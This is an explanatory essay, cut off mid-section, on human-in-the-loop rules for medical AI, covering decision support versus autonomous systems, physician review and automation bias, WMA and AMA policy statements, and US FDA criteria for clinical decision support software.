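# Doctors as Decision-Makers: Human-in-the-Loop Requirements for Medical AI

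## Decision support, autonomy and the doctor's place in the loop

Many laws and professional codes allow software to advise on a patient's care but leave the decision to a doctor. This is called keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person must review or approve what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces before it takes effect. Toro-Tobon (2026) notes in *Clinician in the loop* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians fill this role. People disagree about whether clinical AI should only supplement doctors, whether the doctor's review makes patients safer, and who should be responsible for the harm when a doctor follows bad advice from the software or rejects good advice.

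Most of this software is clinical decision support (CDS), which gives clinicians information or recommendations for preventing, diagnosing or treating a particular patient's illness. In its 2026 *Proposed Policy Positions*, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who work with health data and software, describes "human-in-the-loop" as "widely endorsed but poorly defined". It proposes splitting the idea into four loops: designing the tool, using it at the bedside, approving its purchase and deployment, and monitoring it afterwards. When a law or a medical body requires a human in the loop, that human is usually the person using the tool at the bedside.

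### One patient, four arrangements

A seventy-year-old man who comes to an emergency department with a fever, a cough and a fast pulse may have a bacterial infection that needs an antibiotic now, or a virus, which antibiotics can't treat. Laboratory cultures can help to identify the cause, but they take 48 to 72 hours. Until then the doctor has to make an informed guess, as Hueda-Zavaleta, Flores-Palacios and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, a review of software built for this decision. Researchers have linked delays in effective treatment to a 20% rise in deaths among patients with severe infections by Gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes *E. coli*. But an unnecessary course of antibiotics exposes the man to side effects and helps resistant bacteria to spread.

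A hospital that has a program to read a patient's record and test results can use it in his care in four ways, without changing the program or its model.

A medical AI system can display a risk score, such as a 70% probability of bacterial infection. Nothing happens until the doctor acts, and the doctor must decide whether to treat, with which drug and at what dose.

An AI program can recommend a particular antibiotic and dose, which the doctor accepts, changes or rejects. This is still decision support with a human in the loop, since no drug reaches the patient without a doctor's signature. But the doctor now has to check a finished order for errors, whereas a program that gave only a score would leave the doctor to write the plan. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this shift as one "from decision-maker to AI reviewer", with the clinician as the "final filter".

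An AI system can alert a doctor that it plans to order an antibiotic, then send the order to the pharmacy fifteen minutes later unless the doctor stops it. Here the human is on the loop: the AI acts, and a person monitors it and can step in. If the doctor is busy with a cardiac arrest next door, the patient still gets the antibiotic, whereas a system that could only recommend the drug would leave him without it until the doctor signed the order. Neither default is safe in itself. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which classifies AI for the codes that American doctors use in billing, also distinguishes between stopping an action beforehand and interrupting it once it has begun. One level of software must allow a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action before it happens. At the next level, the software's actions begin automatically and continue until a physician or other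 qualified professional intervenes. This difference matters if the patient turns out to be allergic to the antibiotic, because stopping the drug after the first dose would do little to protect him.

Finally, the system can order the drug alone. A system is autonomous when its output takes effect on a patient's care without a clinician's approval of that case. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes automated systems that pass difficult cases to staff under criteria set in advance, while staff still monitor safety and outcomes. The physician's role becomes what *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* calls "ex ante authorization and ex post supervision", meaning that the physician gives permission beforehand and checks afterwards. By this definition, the order-unless-stopped program is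 also autonomous every time a doctor lets an order run without looking at it. It can still be called "on the loop", because that term refers to the doctor's supervision.

In American documents, "autonomous" AI can include software with a human in the loop. An earlier version of the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* divided "autonomous" AI into three levels. The lowest covers software that offers options that a physician must act to implement, such as a program that recommends a drug. The current revision takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*.

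A product can also move from one arrangement to another without any change to its code. In Utah, a chatbot named Doctronic renews prescriptions under a state pilot program. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that human doctors were reviewing every refill order during the program's initial phase, and that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Without the reviewers, the same chatbot would change from decision support to autonomous AI. AMIA wants the strictest regulation for fully autonomous systems and notes that people generally see clinician-mediated software as lower risk. This ranking assumes that the clinician's review reduces the risk, and whether it does is an empirical question.

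### What the review is for

A rule that a doctor must review the software's output leaves open what the doctor should look for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers rarely specify this, and list nine possible reasons for involving a person in an automated decision. Some, such as preserving jobs or slowing the process down, have little to do with safety. In medicine, three roles matter most.

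One purpose of keeping a doctor in the loop is to catch the software's errors. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's physical surroundings instead of the patients' disease. A doctor who has listened to a feverish patient's chest might notice that the program's reading makes no sense. The effectiveness of such checks varies. Crootof and colleagues give an example from outside medicine, a Michigan state system that accused people of unemployment-benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, and 44% were still wrong when a human reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may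 not explain the whole gap.

Another of the doctor's jobs is to fit the decision to the patient, since a recommendation that is right for similar patients in general can be wrong for this one. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available if needed. The estimate is useless for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, even though it is correct for patients in general. The man with the fever might be near the end of a long illness and want no more hospital treatment. He may have told his doctor this without anyone entering it in the record.

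The doctor's remaining job is to answer for the result. Patients want someone they can question, and licensing boards and courts want someone they can hold to account. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must accept the risk and own the outcome however accurate AI becomes, as UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports. Their argument doesn't depend on doctors diagnosing better than the software, but it does require doctors to have some real control. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human may fairly bear responsibility if that person has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Without those, they warn, the human may be only a "liability sponge", a term they take from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang for someone who takes the blame for events outside their control. A 2026 commentary by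 Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, gives nearly the same list from the clinical side: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene.

Evidence about one of these jobs does not settle the others. If an experiment found that doctors miss most of the software's errors, the same doctors might still know which patients refuse transfusions. Holding a doctor legally liable for a prescription does not make the doctor better at spotting a faulty recommendation. Nicholson Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, told the University of Michigan Law School that explaining results to patients with kindness is a different task from double-checking their accuracy, and that hospitals should tell clinicians which they expect.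 The jobs could also be divided, with a pharmacist checking the dose, a family doctor talking to the patient, and the hospital carrying the liability.

### Measuring errors, and naming the ways review fails

The sensitivity of a yes-or-no test is the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose 200 of 1,000 feverish patients have a bacterial infection. The program flags 180 of them, so its sensitivity is 90%. It does not flag 640 of the other 800, so its specificity is 80%. Even with these fairly high figures, nearly half of the 340 patients it flags do not need an antibiotic, because 160 are false alarms.

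The hospital could set the program to flag patients more readily, so that it catches 190 of those infected. Crootof and colleagues note that catching more true cases typically brings more false alarms, and here these might rise from 160 to 280. Sensitivity would then be 95% and specificity 65%. Engineering can't settle whether that is an improvement, because the answer depends on how bad a missed infection is compared with an unnecessary drug.

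A doctor's review changes both sensitivity and specificity. If a doctor checks each of the 340 flagged patients, she might cancel the antibiotic for 100 of the 160 who are not infected, but also for 20 of the 180 who are infected and need it. Specificity would then rise from 80% to 92.5%, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 80%. Each cancellation is an override, a clinician's decision to reject an AI output, and the 20 cancellations for infected patients are false overrides because the output was correct. European Union law requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Having this power does not ensure that doctors use it well, and using it can be uncomfortable. In Toro-Tobon's example, an AI tool flags as suspicious a thyroid nodule that the specialist takes for a benign cyst. To override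 the tool, the specialist must document the reasons and reassure the patient, and faces liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that clinicians' review often "collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals", as quoted in *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a post on the health-information forum HIFA. The bias is hard to see in hospital records because, as Poursoltan and colleagues point out, doctors who agree with the software nearly all the time may be trusting it too much, or the software may be right. Disagreement is ambiguous too. In a study they cite of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human reviewers. *Perspectives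 on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes clinicians who both reject correct outputs and accept incorrect ones that fit what they already believed.

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability through reliance on a tool. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, was less concerned. Chehade had once worried that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic methods would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong, but found that fifteen or twenty years later they seldom needed to. This is a fair answer where technology has made the old skill unnecessary, but a weaker one where the doctor is supposed to check the technology, because a reviewer who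 can no longer choose an antibiotic unaided will have trouble recognizing a bad recommendation.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

The rules mostly developed on the assumption that clinicians were better judges than AI, which is no longer true for many written diagnostic tasks. Tanner reports a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, matched or surpassed well-trained physicians. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that this comparison took place in a controlled simulation. Doctors may keep an edge in other tasks, such as weighing treatment options,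 according to The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026).

AI alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same AI, a finding that complicates the case for keeping a human in the loop. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) contrasts this finding with what it calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a human and a computer together will do better than either alone. It adds that such studies do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice, and that many of the participants had never used an advanced generative system. American state and federal laws still limit prescribing to licensed professionals, and Utah could start its refill program only because its officials can waive such laws, as Perrone reports.

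### What different kinds of evidence can show

A medical association's statement is good evidence of what the profession is willing to endorse, and courts and hospitals may take it seriously. But it does little to show that a doctor's review protects patients, particularly because doctors have a stake in the answer. Laws set requirements, but it takes observation to find out whether busy clinicians manage to meet them.

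Laboratory experiments come closest to isolating the doctor's review. Researchers can plant errors in the software's advice, randomly choose which doctors see it, and compare the doctors' answers with the known correct ones. These experiments are less realistic than clinical practice, however, because the doctors have no patient to examine and no risk of a lawsuit.

Running software silently in a hospital, with its outputs hidden from staff, shows how accurate it is on local patients but not whether using it would benefit anyone, because nobody acts on the outputs. Once doctors do act, the records become harder to interpret. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents a patient's decline, the software's prediction of that decline looks wrong afterwards. Poursoltan and colleagues therefore prefer randomised comparisons where feasible. Such a trial can establish whether patients live longer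 or recover sooner, but it normally tests the software, the alert, the staff and their training as one package against ordinary care. To find out what the doctor's review contributed, researchers would need a further group of patients for whom the AI acted alone.

Evidence about real patients is also scarcer than the volume of research suggests. Of the ten studies of antibiotic software in the review by Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues, only three involved doctors using the tool to treat patients. Four compared its advice with doctors' choices without using it in care, and three tested it on old records. The three deployed systems showed signs of benefit, but the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for deaths and very low for every other outcome. One reviewer works for a company that sells such software, which if anything makes their caution more credible.

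A court case shows who paid, on one set of facts and under one jurisdiction's law. Cases reach a judge only after someone has suffered harm and sued, often years after the event, so a hospital could use a program well or badly for a long time without one.

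## What the World Medical Association and other medical bodies have said

The World Medical Association (WMA) is a federation of national medical associations, best known for the Declaration of Helsinki, an ethical code for medical research on people. It cannot bind hospitals or software companies, but it speaks for doctors internationally, and national associations can cite its statements when they lobby governments. Its current position on AI is that the human in the loop must be a licensed physician.

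### From Tbilisi to Porto

The WMA set out its first position in its *Statement on Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, adopted in Tbilisi in 2019. It preferred "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because it expected these systems to work alongside human decision-making. A footnote limited "health care AI" to systems that augment clinicians' work and do not replace it. This definition excluded autonomous programs, and the WMA had no rule for them. It also did not tell doctors to review the software's outputs.

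The WMA rescinded this text at its Porto assembly in October 2025 and adopted a much longer *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*.

| Subject | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's part | Help to design, test and manage AI systems | The same, plus review of AI outputs and final authority over them |
| AI acting independently | Outside the definition | Possible in "specific, well-defined tasks", under human accountability |
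| Liability | Developers, and those who mandate the use of AI | Developers, physicians and healthcare organisations, in proportion to their roles |
| Doctors' skills | More teaching about AI | More teaching about AI, plus upkeep of the skills needed to work without it |
| Overriding the software | No provision | Patients and clinicians can question, review or override a recommendation |
| Refusing AI | No provision | Patients can ask for a human-only assessment where feasible |
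| Compulsory use | Whoever mandates it is liable | No mandate as a condition of a doctor's license, participation or payment |

The WMA's position on liability became less favorable to doctors between 2019 and 2025. In 2019 it reasoned that developers should be liable when a system's output is wrong, because they usually know the most about its risks and can do the most to reduce them. It also held liable anyone who made the system's use compulsory, but it did not list physicians. The WMA added them in 2025, in the same document that gave them the final say. Jack Resneck, who chairs the WMA's council, stressed that authority in the association's press release, *World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration*: "Physicians must stay in control of clinical decisions."

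### The physician-in-the-loop rule

The WMA calls its rule "physician-in-the-loop" and presents it as an extension of the human-in-the-loop principle. A licensed physician, "rather than any user", must review "all AI outputs" and must do so "before they shape clinical care". The physician keeps final authority over each output. When a team is treating the patient, the other licensed professionals should give their views, but the physician keeps ultimate clinical responsibility.

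For the feverish man in the emergency department, the rule permits a program that recommends an antibiotic and waits for the doctor's signature. It forbids one that sends the order after fifteen minutes unless the doctor objects, because the order could take effect before any physician has looked at it. A human on the loop is therefore not enough. Even a risk score on a screen can break the rule. If a triage nurse sees a 70% probability of bacterial infection and moves the man up the queue, the output has affected his care before a physician has seen it. The WMA may not have meant to forbid this, but the words "all" and "before", taken literally, do.

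The WMA is much less specific about what the physician must do during the review. It sets no minimum time and does not require an independent look at the patient. If the software on a busy ward produced 400 outputs a day and a doctor spent thirty seconds on each, the reviews would take three hours and twenty minutes. In the same statement, the WMA asks hospitals to spare doctors "unnecessary cognitive load", both for patient safety and for the doctors' own well-being. To meet both demands, a hospital would have to buy less software, hire more doctors or let the reviews become cursory.

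### Does the statement contradict itself?

The preamble says that in some well-defined tasks AI "may perform independently but always under human accountability". A system hardly seems independent if a physician must review everything it produces.

The independent tasks that the WMA concedes seem to include clinical work. The concession appears in a sentence about AI's effect on human judgment in patient care, and the WMA later says that the need for explanation should grow with "the degree of autonomy granted to the system", which would be odd if no clinical system could have any autonomy. The tasks could be read as purely administrative, such as booking appointments, because the WMA treats administrative systems separately and asks only for "appropriate human oversight" of them.

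A better reading, which leaves no phrase in the statement redundant, separates doing a task from acting on the result. Software might measure a tumor on a scan without human guidance, much as a laboratory machine counts blood cells, and a physician would then look at the measurement before using it to choose a treatment. "Independently" describes the measuring, and the physician-in-the-loop rule applies to how the measurement is used.

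This reading still leaves out the systems people argue about most. If a program examines a photograph of a patient's eye and tells her to come back in a year, that advice is her care, and there is no later step where a physician could review it. On this reading, the program breaks the rule. If the WMA intended to allow it, then "all AI outputs" does not mean all of them, and the statement neither lists exempt tasks nor gives a test for choosing them.

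The WMA holds that final responsibility and accountability for diagnosis and treatment "must always lie with the physician", but it also wants liability to be "shared and proportional", without "defaulting to a single actor alone". These positions are consistent if professional responsibility is separate from legal liability. A surgeon answers to the patient for the decision to implant an artificial hip, and can lose her license if that decision was reckless, but the manufacturer pays if the hip was defective. Similarly, a doctor could owe the patient an explanation for an AI-assisted diagnosis while the developer paid most of the damages.

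That is probably what the WMA had in mind, but its statement uses "accountability" both for what must always rest with the physician and for what everyone should share. The hard case is a doctor who checked an output with reasonable care and missed an error that no reasonable doctor would have caught. Under proportional liability, she should probably pay little or nothing, but a lawyer suing her could quote the sentence about final responsibility. She is the kind of "liability sponge" that Crootof and colleagues warn about, and the WMA's statement protects her only if courts give more weight to its paragraph on liability than to the one on accountability.

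### Keeping skills, reporting harm and refusing AI

To guard against deskilling, the WMA also says that delegating tasks to AI must not erode the skills doctors need to provide safe care or to work when the system is down. It asks healthcare organisations to provide continuing education, refresher sessions in simulation and written procedures for working without the software. These measures are sensible, but the WMA does not specify how often doctors should practise or how to detect lost skills.

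The WMA warns that clinicians without a real way to challenge an AI output may reject valuable tools or rely too heavily on opaque ones. It also wants hospitals to track how AI recommendations relate to doctors' final decisions. Researchers could use these records to count false overrides, but managers could also use them to identify the doctors who disagree with the software most often. A separate clause bars hospitals from using data about clinicians to penalize them. This protection matters because a doctor who expects a reprimand for each override will soon stop overriding.

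Under the provision on incidents, physicians "must be empowered" to report incidents and to question outcomes that result from AI. The provision leaves doctors free to report but does not require them to, and it does not specify a body to receive or publish the reports. In aviation, pilots can learn from one another's near misses only because someone collects the reports.

The WMA says patients should be able, "where feasible", to refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment. They should also be able to dispute a recommendation they believe is wrong, including one an insurer uses to decide on coverage. Where a hospital has built AI so deeply into its systems that patients cannot refuse it, the WMA says their data must remain anonymous and untraceable. This addresses privacy but not a patient's objection to having a machine judge her case. It is also unclear how software could advise on a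 particular patient's treatment from data that nobody can trace to her.

### The American Medical Association's year of votes

The American Medical Association (AMA) also chose the term "augmented intelligence" in its first policy on the subject, adopted in 2018 (*AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence*). Its later policy has its own physician-in-the-loop rule, which requires a "qualified human" at specified points in clinical decisions that AI influences. The AMA defines this person as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. Tyroch (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution by a member physician, reprints the rule among the AMA's existing positions.

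The AMA's standard is stricter than the WMA's in one respect, because the WMA requires only a medical license. Under the AMA's standard, a family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs would not count as a qualified human for software that reads them, although clinics without an eye specialist may have the most use for such software. In other respects the AMA is more flexible. It wants a qualified human in the loop "with few exceptions", while the WMA's definition allows none, and it wants the physician's judgment to come earlier in a patient's care as the potential for harm rises. It also plans for autonomous AI, whose developers must carry insurance and accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. The AMA says physicians who had no reason to suspect a problem with a tool should not be liable for how it performs, which is much more favorable to a doctor facing an undetectable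 error than the WMA's wording.

By 2026 autonomous systems were already being tested. Tyroch's resolution cited the Utah pilot in which Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions, a bill in Congress on letting AI prescribe drugs, and model legislation for an autonomous AI "provider" from the Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group. It asked the AMA to draft laws that would keep AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling AI to obtain an independent license.

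The AMA's House of Delegates, its policymaking assembly, took up this resolution and two related ones in June. According to the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), the committee that heard testimony recommended that the AMA seek laws "prohibiting the use of artificial intelligence (AI) as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool". The delegates dropped the ban and voted instead for laws that would set conditions on autonomous and semiautonomous AI. These tools would have to work within the physician-led team "at the direction of the treating physician", respect continuity of care, have auditable data showing safety and efficacy, and comply with relevant regulation and the AMA's other policies on AI. The delegates also ordered a study of how regulators might license autonomous systems. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026),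 the AMA's own account of the meeting, lists the same conditions.

"At the direction of" could still allow a program to work autonomously. For example, a physician could direct a program to renew blood-pressure prescriptions for all her stable patients and then never look at an individual renewal. The AMA's older policy would still call for a qualified human in the loop, so the program would have to count as one of the few exceptions. The resolution kept the title "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence", and the AMA's press release, *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, described AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". Both suggest a stricter limit than the text the delegates adopted.

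*AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a MedPage Today report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital, describes the floor debate. Avani Patel, a physician from Mississippi, described a program that diagnosed a patient with diabetes because it misread a hemoglobin of 11.2 as an HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. An HbA1c of 11.2% means badly controlled diabetes, whereas a hemoglobin of 11.2 grams per deciliter means mild anemia at most. A doctor who glanced at the lab report could catch this kind of mistake. But Patel heard the story from another delegate, and a single story can't show how often software makes such mistakes or how often doctors catch them. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, who spoke for the American Academy of Family Physicians, wanted more study before any vote. Her academy supports AI where physicians can verify its output.

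In August the AMA took a different approach with *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework released with the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), a nonprofit that promotes digital health technology. The framework lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and training the next generation. It has no rule about who approves which output. The AMA writes that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today." Work can move to other professionals, to patients or to technology, and physicians help decide what can safely move.

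This position is more durable than a rule about outputs, because it would still hold if software came to diagnose better than doctors do, but it is also harder to test. The framework grew out of a closed-door session that DiMe and the AMA held in Washington in May, *Defining the Role of the Physician in the Digital and AI Era* (2026). One objective on DiMe's agenda (2026) was to "articulate the enduring, non-delegable responsibilities of physicians". The organizers had already decided that such responsibilities exist, and left the participants to name them.

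In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, defended the framework the same week that an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* argued for autonomous AI. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," Whyte said, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine, which he called "an art". This second argument may weaken his case, because if diagnostic tests are not the practice of medicine, it is less clear why a physician should have to control every one of them.

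In October the AMA published a framework on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves. Bruce (2026) reports its principle in the title *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, which implies that a system with enough evidence could have some authority. Another October framework splits liability among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In November the AMA announced new policy, under the heading *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, that rules out a physician's license for software. A separate license made for machines and limited to certain tasks is a different proposal.

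### Physician, clinician or human?

Other bodies agree that a person should stay in charge but differ over which person. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, said in a 2024 position paper that AI should complement, not supplant, the decision-making of "physicians and other clinicians". The World Health Organization set a broader standard in its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health, under which humans should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions, with points of human supervision during both the development and the use of a system. A hospital could meet that standard by auditing a program's results every week, but this would fall far short of the WMA's rule.

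Medical regulators approach AI as a matter of professional discipline. The US Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors and can revoke those licenses, adopted guidance in 2024 that makes physicians responsible for their use of AI and accountable for resulting harm. Britain's General Medical Council likewise holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI's help. These bodies write about physicians because they regulate physicians. Their guidance establishes that a doctor can't blame the software, but it doesn't imply that a nurse or pharmacist can't review the software.

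The WMA itself has used the wider wording. It belongs to the World Health Professions Alliance, along with the international federations of nurses, pharmacists, dentists and physiotherapists. In the alliance's *EB158 Individual Statement* to the World Health Organization's executive board, the WMA spoke for all five professions and cited its own policy on AI, but asked that "licensed health professionals retain final clinical authority". It did not ask the other professions to endorse a rule that puts physicians above them. A joint text shows only what every member could sign, though, and the nurses and pharmacists may never have objected to "physician" in the WMA's own statement.

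The choice between "physician" and "clinician" has practical consequences. In many American states, nurse practitioners can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs without a physician. Under the WMA's rule, a nurse practitioner could prescribe an antibiotic on her own judgment but would need a physician's review if a program had suggested the same drug. A pharmacist who routinely checks doses would likewise need a physician to review doses calculated by a program. "Clinician" avoids these results because it allows review by whoever is already competent and licensed to make the decision.

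### Norms, interests and the profession's reply

These statements set out the profession's norms, not evidence about safety. The WMA's 2025 statement cites no studies, and the only numbered reference in its 2019 statement is to a market-research page about technology companies that bought AI start-ups. The AMA demands data on the safety and efficacy of autonomous tools but sets no similar test for the physician's review, which it assumes is valuable. Its Council on Science and Public Health conceded in June, as Henry reports, that the long-term effect of AI on patients' outcomes is undetermined. That uncertainty also applies to AI supervised by a doctor.

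Doctors also have income and standing at stake. At the June meeting that debated AI, delegates adopted language opposing a plan to let advanced practice nurses work outside physician-led teams at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to the AMA's committee report. A critic could fairly suspect that the AMA objects to any rival for physicians' work, whether a nurse or a program. Leanna Knight, a delegate from Rhode Island, did not ease that suspicion when she told the meeting, "We have all made huge sacrifices to become a physician."

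Parts of the profession's reply are good. The delegates chose conditions and a study instead of the ban that their committee recommended, although the ban would have protected their jobs better. The August framework accepts that doctors will lose some of their present tasks. The WMA asks its members to take final responsibility for decisions that software helped to make, which would be odd if the aim were only to protect their own position. The AMA's eagerness to place liability on developers weakens that last point, although developers often know more about the faults in their products.

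Knight also feared that health systems would deploy autonomous AI mostly in poor communities, leaving vulnerable patients with "algorithmic care" while everyone else saw a physician. Whether those patients would be worse off depends on the care they have now. In *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, which accompanies the August framework, the AMA acknowledges that too many patients face delayed or limited access to care. For a patient facing a months-long wait for an appointment, the alternative to the software may be no care at all, and requiring a physician to review every output would help her only if a physician were available.

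## How United States law makes the doctor's review a legal test

Under the main US federal statute on medical devices, clinical software is a device if a professional can't check the reasons behind its advice. If she can, and the software meets the statute's other conditions, it may be exempt from the device rules, which can require a company to obtain clearance or approval from the FDA before selling it. The statute does not require a doctor to actually review what the software produces.

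This boundary comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section removes several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including programs for hospital administration and electronic patient records. Under clause 520(o)(1)(E), clinical decision support (CDS) software is also excluded if it meets four criteria, and is then called non-device CDS.

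The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance whose current version dates from January 29, explains how the agency reads these criteria. The guidance is not binding, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute. In practice, though, the FDA's interpretation determines how broad the exemption is, as the law firm Polsinelli points out in *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026).

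### The four criteria

| Criterion | What the statute requires | Example that meets it | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals (Criterion 1) | The software does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from measuring equipment | Using a potassium level from the patient's record | Working out the potassium level from the laboratory instrument's raw response |
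| Information (Criterion 2) | It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, about the patient or in general | Using a radiologist's written report | Using information from sources that nobody can verify |
| Recommendation (Criterion 3) | It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | A ranked list of arthritis treatments for a doctor | An insulin-dose calculator for patients |
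| Review (Criterion 4) | It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on it | Treatment options for kidney failure, shown with the guidelines behind them | An alarm for stroke |

The signals criterion depends on how processed the data are when the software receives them. A program may use a single glucose result from the laboratory, but a program that analyzes readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device. The FDA calls repeated measurements a "pattern" and accepts that there is a continuum from one sample to a constant stream. In its examples, vital signs from separate appointments generally do not form a pattern, while hourly pulse and oxygen readings do, as do five consecutive intervals between heartbeats. For the feverish man in the emergency department, a program could use the pulse a nurse took when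 he arrived, but a program that tracked his pulse every hour would be a device.

This criterion does not depend on the doctor. Software that analyzes a heart tracing is still a device, even though a cardiologist can read the tracing herself and so check the software's reading better than any written explanation would allow. A professional's ability to review is necessary for the exemption but not sufficient.

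Congress also let the Secretary of Health and Human Services reverse the exemption for a type of software. The Secretary can return it to FDA oversight, after public comment, if the Secretary finds that it would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Act also requires a published report every two years on the software it excludes, as the FDA explains in one of these reports.

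### What a professional must be able to review

The review criterion makes the human in the loop a legal test, and the FDA recommends what a developer should supply to meet it. The software or its labeling should identify the intended use, users and patients, along with the medical information the program needs and how to obtain it. It should also describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that a professional can judge whether it will work for her own patients. Each output should come with the relevant facts about the patient and a note of anything missing or corrupted. A program that recommended an antibiotic for the feverish man might list his last course of antibiotics among the facts it used, and warn that it found no record of his allergies.

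Two examples in the guidance show how this information affects a program's classification. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, and the other ranks treatments for a patient with depression. Both use a database of clinical studies and the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and neither is for urgent use. The chemotherapy program gives the doctor the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study, identifies the studies that best match the patient and includes the warnings from the drugs' labels. The depression program omits the full reports, the matching studies and the warnings. The FDA classes the chemotherapy program as non-device CDS and the depression program as a device. The depression program's developer could avoid device regulation by supplying the missing information, without changing the program's recommendations.

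A large training set does not make up for missing explanations. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram also fails the review criterion, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The doctor cannot tell which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables drove its advice.

Documentation doesn't help a doctor who has no time to read it, so the FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the review criterion. Its reason is automation bias, which can lead a doctor to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA expects both errors to become more common when a decision is urgent. It also considers how automated the software is. The program that orders an antibiotic for the feverish man unless a doctor stops it within fifteen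 minutes would almost certainly be a device, because it acts in place of the doctor's judgment and gives her little time to intervene.

### How the FDA loosened its reading in 2026

The FDA published drafts of its guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the final version was much narrower than the 2019 draft, so many kinds of software that had seemed exempt no longer were. Healthcare Dive reported that the final version brought several tools under the agency's oversight, including those that predict a patient's risk of sepsis or stroke.

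On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance without asking for public comment. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), compares each criterion in the two versions and finds that the recommendation criterion changed most.

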